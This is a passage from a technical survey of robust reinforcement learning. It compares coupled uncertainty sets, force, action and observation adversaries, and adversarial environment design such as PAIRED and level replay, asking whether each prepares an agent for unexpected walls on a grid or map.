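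Sources disagree about how useful k-rectangular and r-rectangular sets are in general. Kumar and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that these sets are either equivalent to s-rectangular ones or intractable. Grand-Clément counts both among the coupled sets that remain tractable under additional assumptions. The two views are easier to reconcile given that his theorem on the need for rectangularity covers all possible rewards, and he notes that several coupled models keep good properties if rewards depend only on the current state and action.

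Kumar and colleagues propose a set in which all rows share one budget $\beta$, so a large change in one state leaves less for the others. They measure the total change with an $L_p$ norm, and for $p=2$ the set is the ball in their picture. They point out that the known hardness proof needs many separate constraints, while this set has a single limit on total change. Their main step is to write the set as a union of (s,a)-rectangular sets, one for each way $b$ of dividing the budget among the rows. For a policy $\pi$, the worst-case return is then

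$$J^{\pi}_{\mathcal{U}}=J^{\pi}-\gamma\max_{b,k}\frac{\langle k,v^{\pi}\rangle\,\langle d^{\pi},b^{\pi}\rangle}{1+\gamma\langle k,v^{\pi}_{b}\rangle}.$$

$J^{\pi}$, $v^{\pi}$ and $d^{\pi}$ are the policy's return, state values and occupancy in the nominal environment, and $b^{\pi}$ is the average of the budget shares over the policy's actions. The vector $k$ is the direction in which the adversary shifts probability, and $v^{\pi}_{b}$ are the state values if $b^{\pi}$ replaced the reward. The term $\langle d^{\pi},b^{\pi}\rangle$ is large when the adversary uses its budget in states the policy visits often.

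This is an advance for coupled uncertainty, but it does not cover walls. The formula uses one direction $k$ for every row, but each blocked move shifts probability from a different target cell to a different current cell. Kumar and colleagues also assume a radius small enough that every member of the set is a valid kernel. On the bare grid, where most probabilities are 0, any positive radius would make some of them negative.

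Discarding the invalid kernels does not solve the problem on its own. For $p=2$, closing one interior cell blocks four moves and needs a budget of $\sqrt{8}\approx2.83$, while blocking the two moves into the goal needs only 2. Any budget shared across states that is large enough to close one interior cell therefore also lets the adversary cut off the goal. A shared budget also fails to reproduce the correlation a wall creates, because closing one cell leaves less budget for closing its neighbours, while a wall closes neighbouring cells at the same time.

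*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) gives examples of coupling that are more like a wall. For instance, patients' responses to treatment may depend on shared genetic or demographic factors, so an error about one factor changes many transitions together, though not necessarily in the linear way that r-rectangular sets require. The row of the gap is a shared factor of this kind. For general coupled sets, Wang and Si list several recent methods that improve a policy in small steps. One of them, by Li and colleagues, can find a policy's true worst case but requires significant computation.

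Coupled sets also change the kind of policy an algorithm has to search for. The table lists Grand-Clément's results on this alongside the results on computation. It covers closed sets and an adversary that picks one kernel for the whole episode. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members.

| Uncertainty set | What the best policy may need | Finding the worst case of a memoryless policy |
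|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | Neither memory nor randomness | Bellman recursion |
| s-rectangular and convex | Randomness | Bellman recursion |
| s-rectangular, not convex | Memory | Bellman recursion |
| Coupled, a short list of kernels | Memory | Evaluate the policy under each kernel |
| Coupled, defined by general constraints | Memory | NP-hard in general |

The agent needs memory, and Wang and Si solve the problem by having it use that memory to learn as it acts. They study tasks that continue indefinitely, measure performance by the average reward per step, and let the adversary commit to one kernel from any set, coupled or not. Regret is the gap between the reward the agent would collect at the best achievable average and the reward it actually collects. If the agent's regret per step shrinks to zero under every kernel in the set, its policy is optimal for the robust problem.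 The agent needs no robust Bellman equation, because it learns from experience which environment it is in.

Suppose the agent on the grid returns to the start each time it reaches the goal, and the one-gap wall stays where it is. The first journey takes at most 21 steps, and every later one takes 14. The agent loses at most seven steps in total, worth half of one goal reward, and its long-run average reward is the same as if it had known the gap from the beginning.

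The approach requires that mistakes be reversible. Wang and Si assume, roughly, that the agent can get from any state it keeps visiting to any other, and they construct a task without this property in which every policy's regret keeps growing in proportion to time. For example, if one of two identical doors leads to a pit with no way out, the agent can learn which door is safe only by risking the pit.

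Long-run averages can also hide very poor early performance. To limit these early losses, Wang and Si design a policy that starts with the best plan for the worst-case kernel and tests statistically whether the observed transitions fit that kernel. If they don't, the agent switches to learning for the rest of the current stage. The policy's expected shortfall against the robust average stays below a constant, however long the task lasts. This is useful for a robot that works in the same building for months, but a robot with only one attempt may have no later journeys in which to use what it learned.

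## Training against an adversary that pushes, acts or distorts the sensors

The robust Bellman recursion updates a table of states one by one. The states of a robot with continuous joint angles don't fit in a finite table, so researchers often train a second learner, the adversary, to find damaging disturbances while the agent learns to withstand them. Depending on the method, the adversary applies forces to the robot's body, interferes with the agent's actions or falsifies its sensor readings. None of these adversaries can put up a wall directly, and how closely they can reproduce the effect of one depends mostly on how much disturbance they are allowed.

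### Forces on the body

A modelling error can act on a robot like an extra force. For example, if the floor has more friction than in the simulator, it drags on the robot's feet. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) builds a training method, RARL, on this idea. At every step, the agent and an adversary both observe the state, and the agent chooses an action while the adversary chooses a force. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's.

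The agent and the adversary learn in turns. The algorithm holds the adversary's policy fixed, runs a batch of episodes and updates the agent to raise its return. It then holds the agent's policy fixed and updates the adversary to lower that return. Pinto and colleagues repeated this cycle 100 times for balancing a pole and 500 times for tasks in which simulated bodies run, hop, walk or swim. Both have to keep learning because an agent that trains against a fixed adversary may learn to counter only that adversary's policy.

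The designer picks the points where the forces act, such as the middle of the pole, the foot of the one-legged robot Hopper, or both feet of the two-legged Walker2D. The adversary's budget is the largest force it may use.

Walls also act on robots through forces, so RARL could in principle cover them. But a wall pushes back as hard as the robot pushes against it, and it stops whichever part of the body arrives first. A limited force takes longer to stop a body. For example, a force of 50 newtons takes 20 centimetres to stop a 5-kilogram body coasting at 2 metres per second. If the adversary can only push Hopper's foot, it cannot reproduce the effect of a beam at torso height.

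A wall also stands in one place, which the adversary often cannot identify. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (Chen, Liu and Katz, 2026) lists the eleven numbers in Hopper's state: the torso's height and angle, three joint angles and six velocities. The distance travelled is not among them, so an adversary that sees only this state and has no memory cannot recognise a fixed point on the track and block Hopper there.

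Giving the adversary a larger budget does not solve the problem. Pinto and colleagues note that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from completing the task. The limit is the same everywhere, as with equal radii around the nominal kernel, so an adversary strong enough to hold the robot at a doorway can also hold it at the start. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), RARL's adversary can also learn faster than the agent, causing overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training.

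### Replaced and mixed actions

Another family limits the adversary to the agent's own actions. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, proposed two versions, each with a single number $\alpha$ as its budget. In the first, the adversary's action $\bar a$ replaces the agent's action $a$ with probability $\alpha$. In the second, the robot always carries out a mixture of the two:

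$$a_{\text{executed}}=(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\bar a.$$

Tessler and colleagues compare replacement to a sudden push and mixing to a steady force, such as the effect of a robot being heavier than expected.

Suppose an action is a number from −1 (full speed backward) to 1 (full speed forward). If the agent chooses 1 and the adversary chooses −1, the mixed action is $1-2\alpha$, so the adversary can stop a full-strength action only if $\alpha$ is at least 0.5. At $\alpha=0.1$, the agent keeps 80 per cent of its strength. The adversary can then stop only actions up to $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, or about 11 per cent of full strength. The agent can overcome this by pushing harder, but that is a poor response to the wall it will meet later.

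When an adversary replaces some of the agent's actions, it chooses the new action but not when the replacement happens, which is random. If each move is replaced with probability $\alpha=0.1$, the probability that the adversary takes over five given moves in a row is $0.1^5=0.00001$, or one in 100,000, whereas a wall would block all five attempts to move through it.

Tessler and colleagues tried values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 on Hopper and chose 0.1 for both versions. Even at 0.2, a full-strength action keeps 60 per cent of its strength under mixing, and the probability of five replacements in a row is 0.00032.

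On the eight-by-eight grid, the worst adversary with a replacement probability of 0.1 moves the agent away from the goal whenever it replaces an action. This raises the average journey from 14 steps to about 17.3. The expected delay depends only on how far the agent is from the goal, so the shortest routes are still tied, as they were when moves could fail.

Increasing $\alpha$ in every task can hurt performance even at low values. In the pole-balancing task, the agent trained with replacement at $\alpha = 0.1$ did worse than an ordinary agent. Tessler and colleagues suggest this may have happened because they had tuned the settings on Hopper, or because the adversary was too strong for the task. If the adversary was too strong, a value of 0.5 would probably make many tasks unlearnable.

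They also mention that the budget could depend on the state, as $\alpha(s)$. Giving the adversary full control near a suspected wall and none elsewhere would not reproduce the wall's effect, because a wall blocks only moves into it, while $\alpha(s)=1$ takes over every move from that cell, including moves away from the wall. For the six-cell wall with a gap at each end, the cells next to the wall include both gaps, so the agent would lose control in the openings it needs. Giving the adversary full control inside the wall's own cells instead would turn them into traps and teach the agent a detour, but only if the designer already knows where the wall will be.

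More recent work has removed the second learner. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, add a disturbance $\delta$ to the action, with no component larger than $\epsilon$, and compute the worst disturbance inside the learning update:

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)\leftarrow R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(s')}\,Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a'+\delta)\Big].$$

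$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)$ estimates the return after action $a$ in state $s$ if the worst disturbances occur from then on. The agent updates its policy to increase a weighted combination of this value and the ordinary one. If increasing the two values would require conflicting changes to the policy, the version for deterministic policies removes the conflicting part of each change. The method avoids training an adversary and limits the loss of performance when nothing disturbs the agent.

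To stop a full-strength action of 1, as a wall would, the adversary needs an $\epsilon$ of at least 1, which is half the range of possible actions. The recursion also takes the minimum separately in each next state $s'$, as in a rectangular set. Nie and colleagues point out that the disturbances can still be correlated over time, because the recursion includes the effects on later steps through the end of the episode.

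According to *Taming the Adversary*, action-robust methods suit uncertain actions better than persistent disturbances of the dynamics. This fits the calculations above, but it is a remark in a literature review. In Tessler and colleagues' tests, agents trained with either version usually coped better than the ordinary agent with body masses not seen in training, even though a changed mass persists for the whole episode.

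### Falsified observations

An observation adversary changes what the agent perceives but not the robot or its surroundings. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, define it as a function $\nu$ that replaces the true state $s$ with a reading $\nu(s)$ from a permitted set $B(s)$. The agent chooses its action from $\nu(s)$, but the next state depends on that action and the true $s$. Usually, $B(s)$ allows each number in the rescaled state to shift by at most $\epsilon$.

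Simply attacking the agent during training can backfire. When Zhang and colleagues attacked half of Hopper's training steps, the agent's return without any attack fell from about 3,168 to 174. Their alternative rests on a bound. For a given policy $\pi$, the loss that the worst adversary can cause satisfies

$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big]\ \le\ c\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),$$

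where $V_\pi$ and $\tilde V_\pi$ are the values without and with the adversary, $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is total variation, and $c$ depends on the rewards and the discount factor but not on the policy. An agent that acts almost the same in states it might confuse has little to lose from confusing them. Training therefore penalises differences between the actions in such states. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged body, this raised the return under the strongest attack from 884 to 6,074.

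In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained an observation adversary and an agent in turns, as in RARL, with $\epsilon$ between 0.05 and 0.15. They found that memory helps, because an agent with false readings must infer its true state from what it has seen and done. On Ant, a four-legged body, an ordinary agent scored −872 under the strongest attack. Adding memory alone raised the score only to −513, but adding adversarial training and the penalty on differing actions as well raised it to 3,765.

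An adversary that distorts observations can keep an agent from its goal, even though it cannot block a path. Suppose a policy goes right along the grid's top row and then down the last column. When the agent reaches the top right corner, the adversary reports that it is one cell further left, so the agent tries to move right and hits the edge. If the adversary repeats the false reading forever, the return is 0, just as if a wall had closed the last column. An agent that ignores its readings and makes seven moves right and seven moves down would still reach the goal without delay, but the same fourteen moves would fail if a real wall crossed the top row. An agent therefore has to distrust its readings to handle this adversary, whereas it has to remember closed cells to handle walls.

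Zhang and colleagues (2020) illustrate the danger with a car that drives into a wall because it relies on an inaccurate position sensor. The wall's expected location is correct, but the car's estimate of its own position is wrong. When an agent meets an unexpected wall, the error is instead in its map. For modelling changes to the environment, Zhang and colleagues recommend robust Markov decision processes rather than observation adversaries.

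Budgets for observations have since become more specific to particular states. Chen, Liu and Katz first added a constant error of 0.4 to one of Hopper's eleven readings at a time. An error in the torso's angle made almost no difference (a return of 3,584 against 3,548 without any error), while the same error in its angular velocity cut the return to 415. They therefore give each reading $i$ in each state $s$ its own limit $r_i(s)$:

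$$B_r(s)=\{\hat s:\ |s_i-\hat s_i|\le r_i(s)\ \text{for every } i\}.$$

Their method maximizes these limits while aiming to keep the loss of return within a chosen tolerance. It only evaluates policies that have already been trained. A budget that varies between states could concentrate disturbances in one region, as a wall does. But the adversary still chooses each state's error separately. Chen, Liu and Katz leave correlations between the readings for future work.

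### Disturbances that cannot change quickly

An adversary with a fixed budget can push hard to the left at one step and hard to the right at the next, which wind rarely does. Liang and colleagues therefore add a second limit. If $p_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, it must satisfy

$$\|p_t\|\le\epsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|p_{t+1}-p_t\|\le\bar\epsilon.$$

In most of the experiments, $\bar\epsilon$ was a fifth of $\epsilon$, so going from full strength in one direction to full strength in the other took ten steps instead of one.

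The training method GRAD keeps a growing collection of agents and another of adversaries. In each round, it finds a mixture of each collection such that neither side could gain by changing its own mixture. It then trains a new agent against adversaries drawn from their mixture, trains a new adversary against agents drawn from theirs, and adds both to the collections. When the adversary disturbed observations under both limits, GRAD's average return was 45 per cent higher than the best earlier method's. When it disturbed actions on Humanoid, GRAD's lead was 40 per cent with the second limit and 17 per cent without it.

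Any disturbance that meets both limits also meets the first, so in theory the second limit can only weaken an adversary. In practice, one of the earlier robust agents did worse against an adversary with a tight second limit and did better as Liang and colleagues loosened it. They explain that the limit narrows the search, which makes effective attacks easier to find. Learned adversaries can therefore miss the worst case, and an agent that has learned to beat its adversary may still be vulnerable to other disturbances within the same budget.

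The second limit restricts how much the disturbance can change from one step to the next, regardless of where the agent is. If the agent leaves a corridor and returns twenty steps later, a wall is still there, but the disturbance may have reversed. The limit also prevents the disturbance from reproducing the sharp edge of a wall. A wall gives no resistance until the agent touches it and full resistance at the next step, but the disturbance needs five steps to rise from zero to full strength.

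### Could an adversary learn to guard a place?

An adversary that chooses a disturbance at every step need not vary it as random draws would. Zhang and colleagues (2020) assume an adversary that always does the same thing in the same state, and note that the best adversary against a fixed policy behaves this way. Such a disturbance is fully persistent. If a neural network produces it, it is usually spatially correlated as well, because neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. A strong enough adversary that knows the agent's position could therefore learn to keep a doorway blocked.

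Training the agent and the adversary in turns may still not produce an agent that can deal with a blocked path. Suppose a room has two doorways and the adversary can guard only one. It learns to guard the left doorway, so the agent learns to use the right one. The adversary then switches to the right, and the agent switches back. The agent faces a guarded doorway in every round, but its final policy fits only the adversary's most recent choice. It is more useful to train against a mixture of adversaries, some guarding the left doorway and some the right, because an agent with memory can then learn to try one doorway and go to the other if the first is blocked.

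This only works if guarding one doorway leaves the other open. The budgets described above do not ensure this, because an adversary that can stop the agent at one doorway can stop it again at the next. Adversaries that edit the layout, covered in the next section, can be designed with this restriction.

Giving the adversary a physical body also restricts it. In *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020), the adversary controls a second robot arm at the same table, where it can get in the way or push the block off the edge. The adversarially trained agent picked up the block in about 50 per cent of attempts, against about 30 per cent for an agent with ordinary training. When the second arm moved at random, the two agents did about equally well. Of the adversaries in this section, this arm is the most like an obstacle, since it takes up space and cannot be in two places at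 once. But the agent sometimes succeeded by pushing the other gripper aside, which it could not do with a fixed obstacle such as a wall.

### Transfer to changes the adversary did not make

Adversarial training can help with changes that differ from the adversary's own disturbances. Pinto and colleagues' adversary applied only forces, yet their agents coped better than ordinary ones with changes in the body's mass or the floor's friction. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues (2021) used a much weaker adversary, which shifted the next state in the agent's learning updates by at most $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007. They then multiplied the masses or friction coefficients by a constant, a change absent from training.

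The trained agents kept a high return over a wider range of masses and frictions on Hopper, Walker2D and Ant. They showed no clear gain on Humanoid or HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. Training with random noise instead of the adversary helped less consistently, so disturbing the agent does not by itself explain the benefit.

These results are evidence that adversarial training can protect against disturbances other than the adversary's own. They provide less evidence about walls, because both changes are uniform.

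Adversarial training can also protect well against some disturbances but less well against others. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) reports that RARL agents, which train against a single adversary, were fairly robust to simple action noise. But they did worse than agents trained against a group of adversaries when each finished policy faced a new adversary trained specifically to defeat it.

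The table lists the changes that researchers used to test each kind of adversarial training.

| Work | The adversary in training | Changes in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues | Pushes chosen points on the body | Mass, friction, a newly trained adversary |
| Tessler and colleagues | Replaces or mixes actions | Mass, random replacement of actions |
| Zhang and colleagues (2021) | Falsifies observations | Six kinds of attack on observations |
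| Liang and colleagues | Disturbs observations, actions or both, without sudden changes | Newly trained adversaries, random replacement of actions |
| Stanton and colleagues | Slightly shifts the next state in learning updates | Mass, friction |
| *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* | Moves a second robot arm | The second arm, moving as trained or at random |

Apart from the second robot arm, none of these tests puts an obstacle in the agent's way. The usual budgets make it unlikely that an agent meets anything like a wall in training, so these methods are not designed for walls. It would take experiments to show whether the trained agents would fail at one. The few obstacle tests that include RARL come from research on keeping several solutions to a task, which a later section covers.

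## Putting obstacles into the training environments

The adversaries in the previous section cannot build obstacles, but worst-case methods can allow them to. A designer who expects walls can fill the uncertainty set with complete layouts. The adversary then picks one layout for the whole episode, so all the cells in a wall stay closed throughout. This is the strongest objection to the claim that worst-case methods are poorly suited to walls. How well this approach works depends on which layouts the agent trains on and how the adversary picks them.

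### Drawing layouts at random

Domain randomization can sample whole obstacle layouts without an adversary. Suppose the simulator places the one-gap wall described earlier before each episode, with the gap equally likely to be in any of the eight rows. An agent that always goes along the top row gets through one wall in eight, for an average return of 0.110. An agent that remembers failed attempts and tries each row in turn averages 0.847, so training to maximize average return strongly favors searching.

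But this works only because the simulator places walls rather than single blocks. If it scattered seven blocks at random over the 62 free cells, they would form a one-gap wall across an inner column about once in ten million draws. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out the same problem in larger mazes, where randomly placed blocks rarely line up into walls.

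A policy with a high average can also fail in some environments. In one of Dennis and colleagues' examples, one policy earns 75 in each of five environments, while five other policies each earn 0 in a different environment and 100 in the remaining four. If 75 counts as a success, only the first policy always succeeds, but each of the others averages 80. Changing how often each environment is drawn doesn't help, because at least one of those five policies will still average 80 or more.

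### Why minimising return seals the goal

An adversary can instead learn to build layouts that expose the agent's weaknesses. If it aims only to make the agent's return as low as possible, its best move is to wall off the goal completely. The table shows this for two policies on the eight-by-eight grid. The fixed-route policy follows the top row and then the last column, and the searching policy tries each row in turn. Regret is again the shortfall from the best possible result, here the best return in that layout.

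| Layout | Return, fixed route | Return, searching | Best possible return | Regret, fixed route | Regret, searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0 | 0 |
| Wall with a gap in the bottom row | 0 | 0.818 | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.060 |
| Sealed goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case for the policy | 0 | 0 | | 0.878 | 0.060 |

As with the rectangular set for this wall, both policies have a worst-case return of 0, so training does not reward searching. The fixed-route policy gets a return of 0 with either the gapped wall or the sealed goal. Once the agent starts finding the gap, only the sealed goal keeps its return at 0, so the adversary switches to that layout. If bumping into a closed cell reduced the return even slightly, an agent that never left the start would have a better worst-case return.

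If the designer removed sealed layouts from the set, an adversary that minimises return would still favour layouts with very long detours, which lower every agent's return, over layouts that a better agent would solve easily.

Regret avoids both problems. It is zero when the goal is sealed off, because no policy could have done better, and a long detour doesn't increase it if the agent takes the shortest route. An adversary that maximises regret therefore picks the wall with a gap against the fixed-route policy, and the agent can lower its worst-case regret from 0.878 to 0.060 by learning to search.

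Dennis and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose some policy succeeds in every solvable layout, and the gap in reward between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of rewards within either group. Then any policy with the smallest worst-case regret also succeeds in every solvable layout. Deterministic policies on the grid meet the reward condition if episodes end after 82 steps. Without a limit, a success can be so slow that discounting makes it worth almost as little as a failure.

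### How PAIRED estimates regret

To calculate regret exactly, the designer would need the best policy for every layout, which *TRACED* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, notes is unknown in complex environments. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, uses a second agent as a substitute. The agent that the designer wants to train is the protagonist, and the second agent is the antagonist. The adversary builds a layout $\theta$, both agents attempt it several times, and the estimate is

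$$\text{regret}(\theta)\approx\max_{\tau^A}U^{\theta}(\tau^A)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\big[U^{\theta}(\tau^P)\big],$$

the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this number, and the protagonist learns to lower it. If the antagonist gets through the gapped wall once with a return of 0.818 and the protagonist never does, the estimate is 0.818. If the goal is sealed, both agents get 0 and so does the adversary.

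This reward also leads the adversary to increase the difficulty gradually. The antagonist earns more for reaching the goal quickly, so the estimate is highest for the easiest layout that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the adversary has to find a harder one.

Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED in mazes of 13 by 13 tiles. The adversary placed the agent and the goal, then up to 50 blocks one at a time. Both agents had a memory and saw only a 5-by-5 patch of tiles. The researchers then tested the protagonist, without further training, in hand-designed mazes. It solved 40 per cent of its trials in the Labyrinth layout and 18 per cent in the Maze layout. Agents trained against a return-minimising adversary solved 10 and 0 per cent, and agents trained on random blocks solved no trials in either. These percentages are rough because each layout had only 50 trials,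 but they show that training against an adversary that can build walls may still work poorly if the adversary's aim is to minimise return.

### Weaknesses and later corrections

PAIRED's guarantee applies only at an equilibrium, where no learner can improve by changing its own policy and the adversary and antagonist cannot improve by changing theirs together. Training is not guaranteed to reach one. The regret estimate also depends on the antagonist's ability. If neither the protagonist nor the antagonist can solve a difficult maze, its estimated regret is zero, the same as if the goal were unreachable. Dennis and colleagues tried replacing the single antagonist with the best agent from a group, but this produced worse results.

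In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found another problem when they applied PAIRED to a car-racing game in which the adversary designs the track. The adversary produced tracks that happened to suit the antagonist better than the protagonist. The protagonist learned habits that worked badly even on simple tracks, and the tracks became simpler over time. On 20 replicas of Formula 1 circuits, PAIRED's protagonist did worse than an agent trained on random tracks.

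Jiang and colleagues propose an alternative without a learned adversary. The simulator draws random layouts, the algorithm scores each one by estimated regret, and the agent returns more often to the layouts with the highest scores. An earlier version, Prioritized Level Replay, also trained the agent on the new random layouts. They prove that this can raise the agent's worst-case regret at equilibrium by up to $2(1-p)$ times the range of possible returns, where $p$ is the share of episodes on selected layouts. If $p$ is one half, this limit equals the whole range, so the bound is uninformative. In their robust version, the agent attempts new layouts so that the algorithm can score them, but learns only from the selected ones.

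One of their scores compares the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a layout, $R_{\max}$, with the return $V(s_t)$ it currently expects at each of the $T$ steps of an episode:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big(R_{\max}-V(s_t)\big).$$

A layout that the agent has solved once but usually fails scores high. A layout whose goal is sealed off scores near zero once the agent expects to fail there. This scoring needs no antagonist, but a solvable layout that the agent has never solved still looks the same as an unsolvable one.

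After 250 million training steps in mazes, the robust version solved more of the test mazes than the original version or an agent trained on random layouts. Both versions needed well under 250 million steps to beat the result PAIRED reached after 3 billion. The agent had learned roughly to follow the wall on its right, which works in many mazes it has never seen. Random search can evidently find useful layouts in a domain like this if the algorithm keeps the few worth repeating.

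According to *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), Rutherford and colleagues found in 2024 that two common regret estimates, including the one above, correlate poorly with learnability. Learnability is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the agent's success rate in a layout. It is zero if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and highest, at 0.25, if it succeeds half the time. Training on layouts with high learnability often worked better than training on those with high estimated regret. But this score is also zero for any solvable layout that the agent never solves.

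Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, likewise report that existing regret estimates miss challenging layouts. They also report that it is difficult to train a learned adversary to tell which of its choices made a layout hard, especially in larger environments. Their method gives the adversary more frequent rewards and uses a new regret estimate. They report that this combination consistently outperforms earlier methods, most clearly in large environments.

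### From physical parameters to whole maps

Training can also be made harder in stages by increasing the budget $\epsilon$ instead of changing the layouts. In *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025), $\epsilon$ is the radius of a Kullback–Leibler ball around the nominal kernel. The algorithm gradually raises $\epsilon$ towards a target, but more slowly when a further increase would greatly reduce the agent's return.

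The tests used noisy observations, randomly replaced actions, and physical parameters that the simulator rescaled once per episode. On Hopper, with each parameter changed by up to 10 per cent, an ordinary agent scored 1,083, an agent trained with a fixed large budget scored 529, and one trained with a gradually increasing budget scored 1,280. This is good evidence for increasing the budget gradually, but none of the tests changed a layout. The method also wouldn't add walls to the bare grid, because these balls contain no walls there.

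*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) comes closer to adding obstacles by changing which objects are present at the start of an episode. Its experiments use Overcooked, a game in which one policy controls two cooks who make and deliver onion soup. An attacker can make up to three changes, such as putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter. The added objects block no route because the cooks already cannot walk through counters.

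Boosted Adversarial Training first searches for objects that make the agent least likely to take its usual actions. The agent then learns by imitation to act in the changed kitchens much as it did in the original one. This step matters because an agent that earns no reward in a changed kitchen has nothing to learn from. Finally, the agent trains by reinforcement learning on a mixture of original and changed kitchens.

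The table shows average scores across the six kitchens for agents trained by self-play, with both cooks learning together. RADIAL is an established robust method that guards against small changes to the agent's input. "Varied starts" means ordinary training on the same mixture of kitchens, without the imitation step.

| Training | No added objects | Random objects | Objects chosen by the attacker |
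|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with extra training time | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starts | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Boosted Adversarial Training | 418 | 249 | 164 |

Wang and Liu conclude that existing robust methods of this kind are unsuitable for such changes. RADIAL, the only established robust method in the comparison, did better than ordinary training when objects were added but worse when they were not. It guarded against input changes of at most 1/255, and an added onion probably changes the input far more than that. Varying the starts alone produced about three quarters of the full method's gain against the attacker. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training in changed kitchens, though the attacker helped choose those kitchens.

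Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, did change the layouts. They trained a simulated wheeled robot with a laser scanner on maps from four generators. One scattered obstacles over open ground (sparse), one built mazes, one joined irregular corridors (graph), and one assembled tiles into warehouses, caverns and similar spaces (tiles). They trained each of four policies on a different generator and a fifth on all four, repeated the training three times, and tested every policy on 1,000 maps from each generator. The table gives success rates in per cent.

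| Trained on | Sparse | Maze | Graph | Tiles | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Maze | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 66.8 |
| Graph | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Tiles | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.1 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

On average, the policies trained on one generator succeeded on 91 per cent of new maps from that generator but only 64 per cent of maps from the others. The policy trained on sparse maps collided in 96.7 per cent of mazes because it drove straight towards the goal. The policy trained on mazes sometimes failed in open spaces, where it overshot the goal and circled it until time ran out.

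The policy trained on all four generators did well on every kind of map in the test, but its training had included all of them. Its 91.5 per cent shows that one policy can learn several kinds of layout, not that it would do well on a new kind.

In another comparison, all policies were trained on the four generators and rewarded for progress along a planned path. Adding a memory raised success in mazes from 70.3 to 81.0 per cent. In a single trial on a real robot, the policy without this memory drove into the same dead end twice and failed, while the one with it recovered and reached the goal. Giving the policy directions from a route planner raised success in mazes further, to 98.8 per cent, but the planner's map included every wall, so this result does not show how the robot would handle a wall missing from its map.

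### What the designer has to supply

With all these methods, the designer must foresee the kind of obstacle, though not its exact position. Suppose an agent has trained only on vertical walls and has learned to go right, moving down a row after each failed attempt. It will get stuck at a horizontal wall whose only gap is at the left edge, because it never had to turn back. An agent that had learned to follow walls would find the gap. Varied layouts might teach this more general habit, but Jiang and colleagues warn that their methods cannot be expected to work if the training layouts differ too much from those the agent meets later.

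The designer must also be able to edit the simulator, and how the adversary edits it can determine whether training succeeds. Dennis and colleagues tried an adversary that went through the maze tile by tile and chose what to put on each. The agents then solved only mazes with an average path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 when the adversary chose positions for up to 50 blocks. Dennis and colleagues suggest the likely reason is that an untrained tile-by-tile adversary builds mostly impossible mazes, so neither agent learns anything and the adversary gets no useful regret signal.

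The amount of extra training varies widely. PAIRED trains three learners instead of one, and the robust replay method spends many episodes only on scoring layouts. Boosted Adversarial Training added 8 million steps to the original 10 million. In Jestel and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained on all four generators used 100 million steps, the same number as each policy trained on a single generator. Its success rate on each generator was at most half a percentage point below that of the policy trained only on that generator.

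## Randomness in actions and spread over states

Training on varied layouts works only if the designer can guess what the obstacles will look like. With an entropy bonus, the designer doesn't have to guess, because the agent trains only in the nominal environment and gets a small extra reward for varying either its actions or the places it visits. The bonus is meant to teach the agent several ways of reaching the goal, so that at least one still works if a wall blocks the others.

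### Two kinds of entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution is spread. The policy entropy in state $s$ is

$$\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

with natural logarithms. It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action in $s$, and $\log A$ if it takes all $A$ actions equally often. State entropy applies the same formula to the occupancy:

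$$\mathcal{H}(d^\pi)=-\sum_s d^\pi(s)\log d^\pi(s).$$

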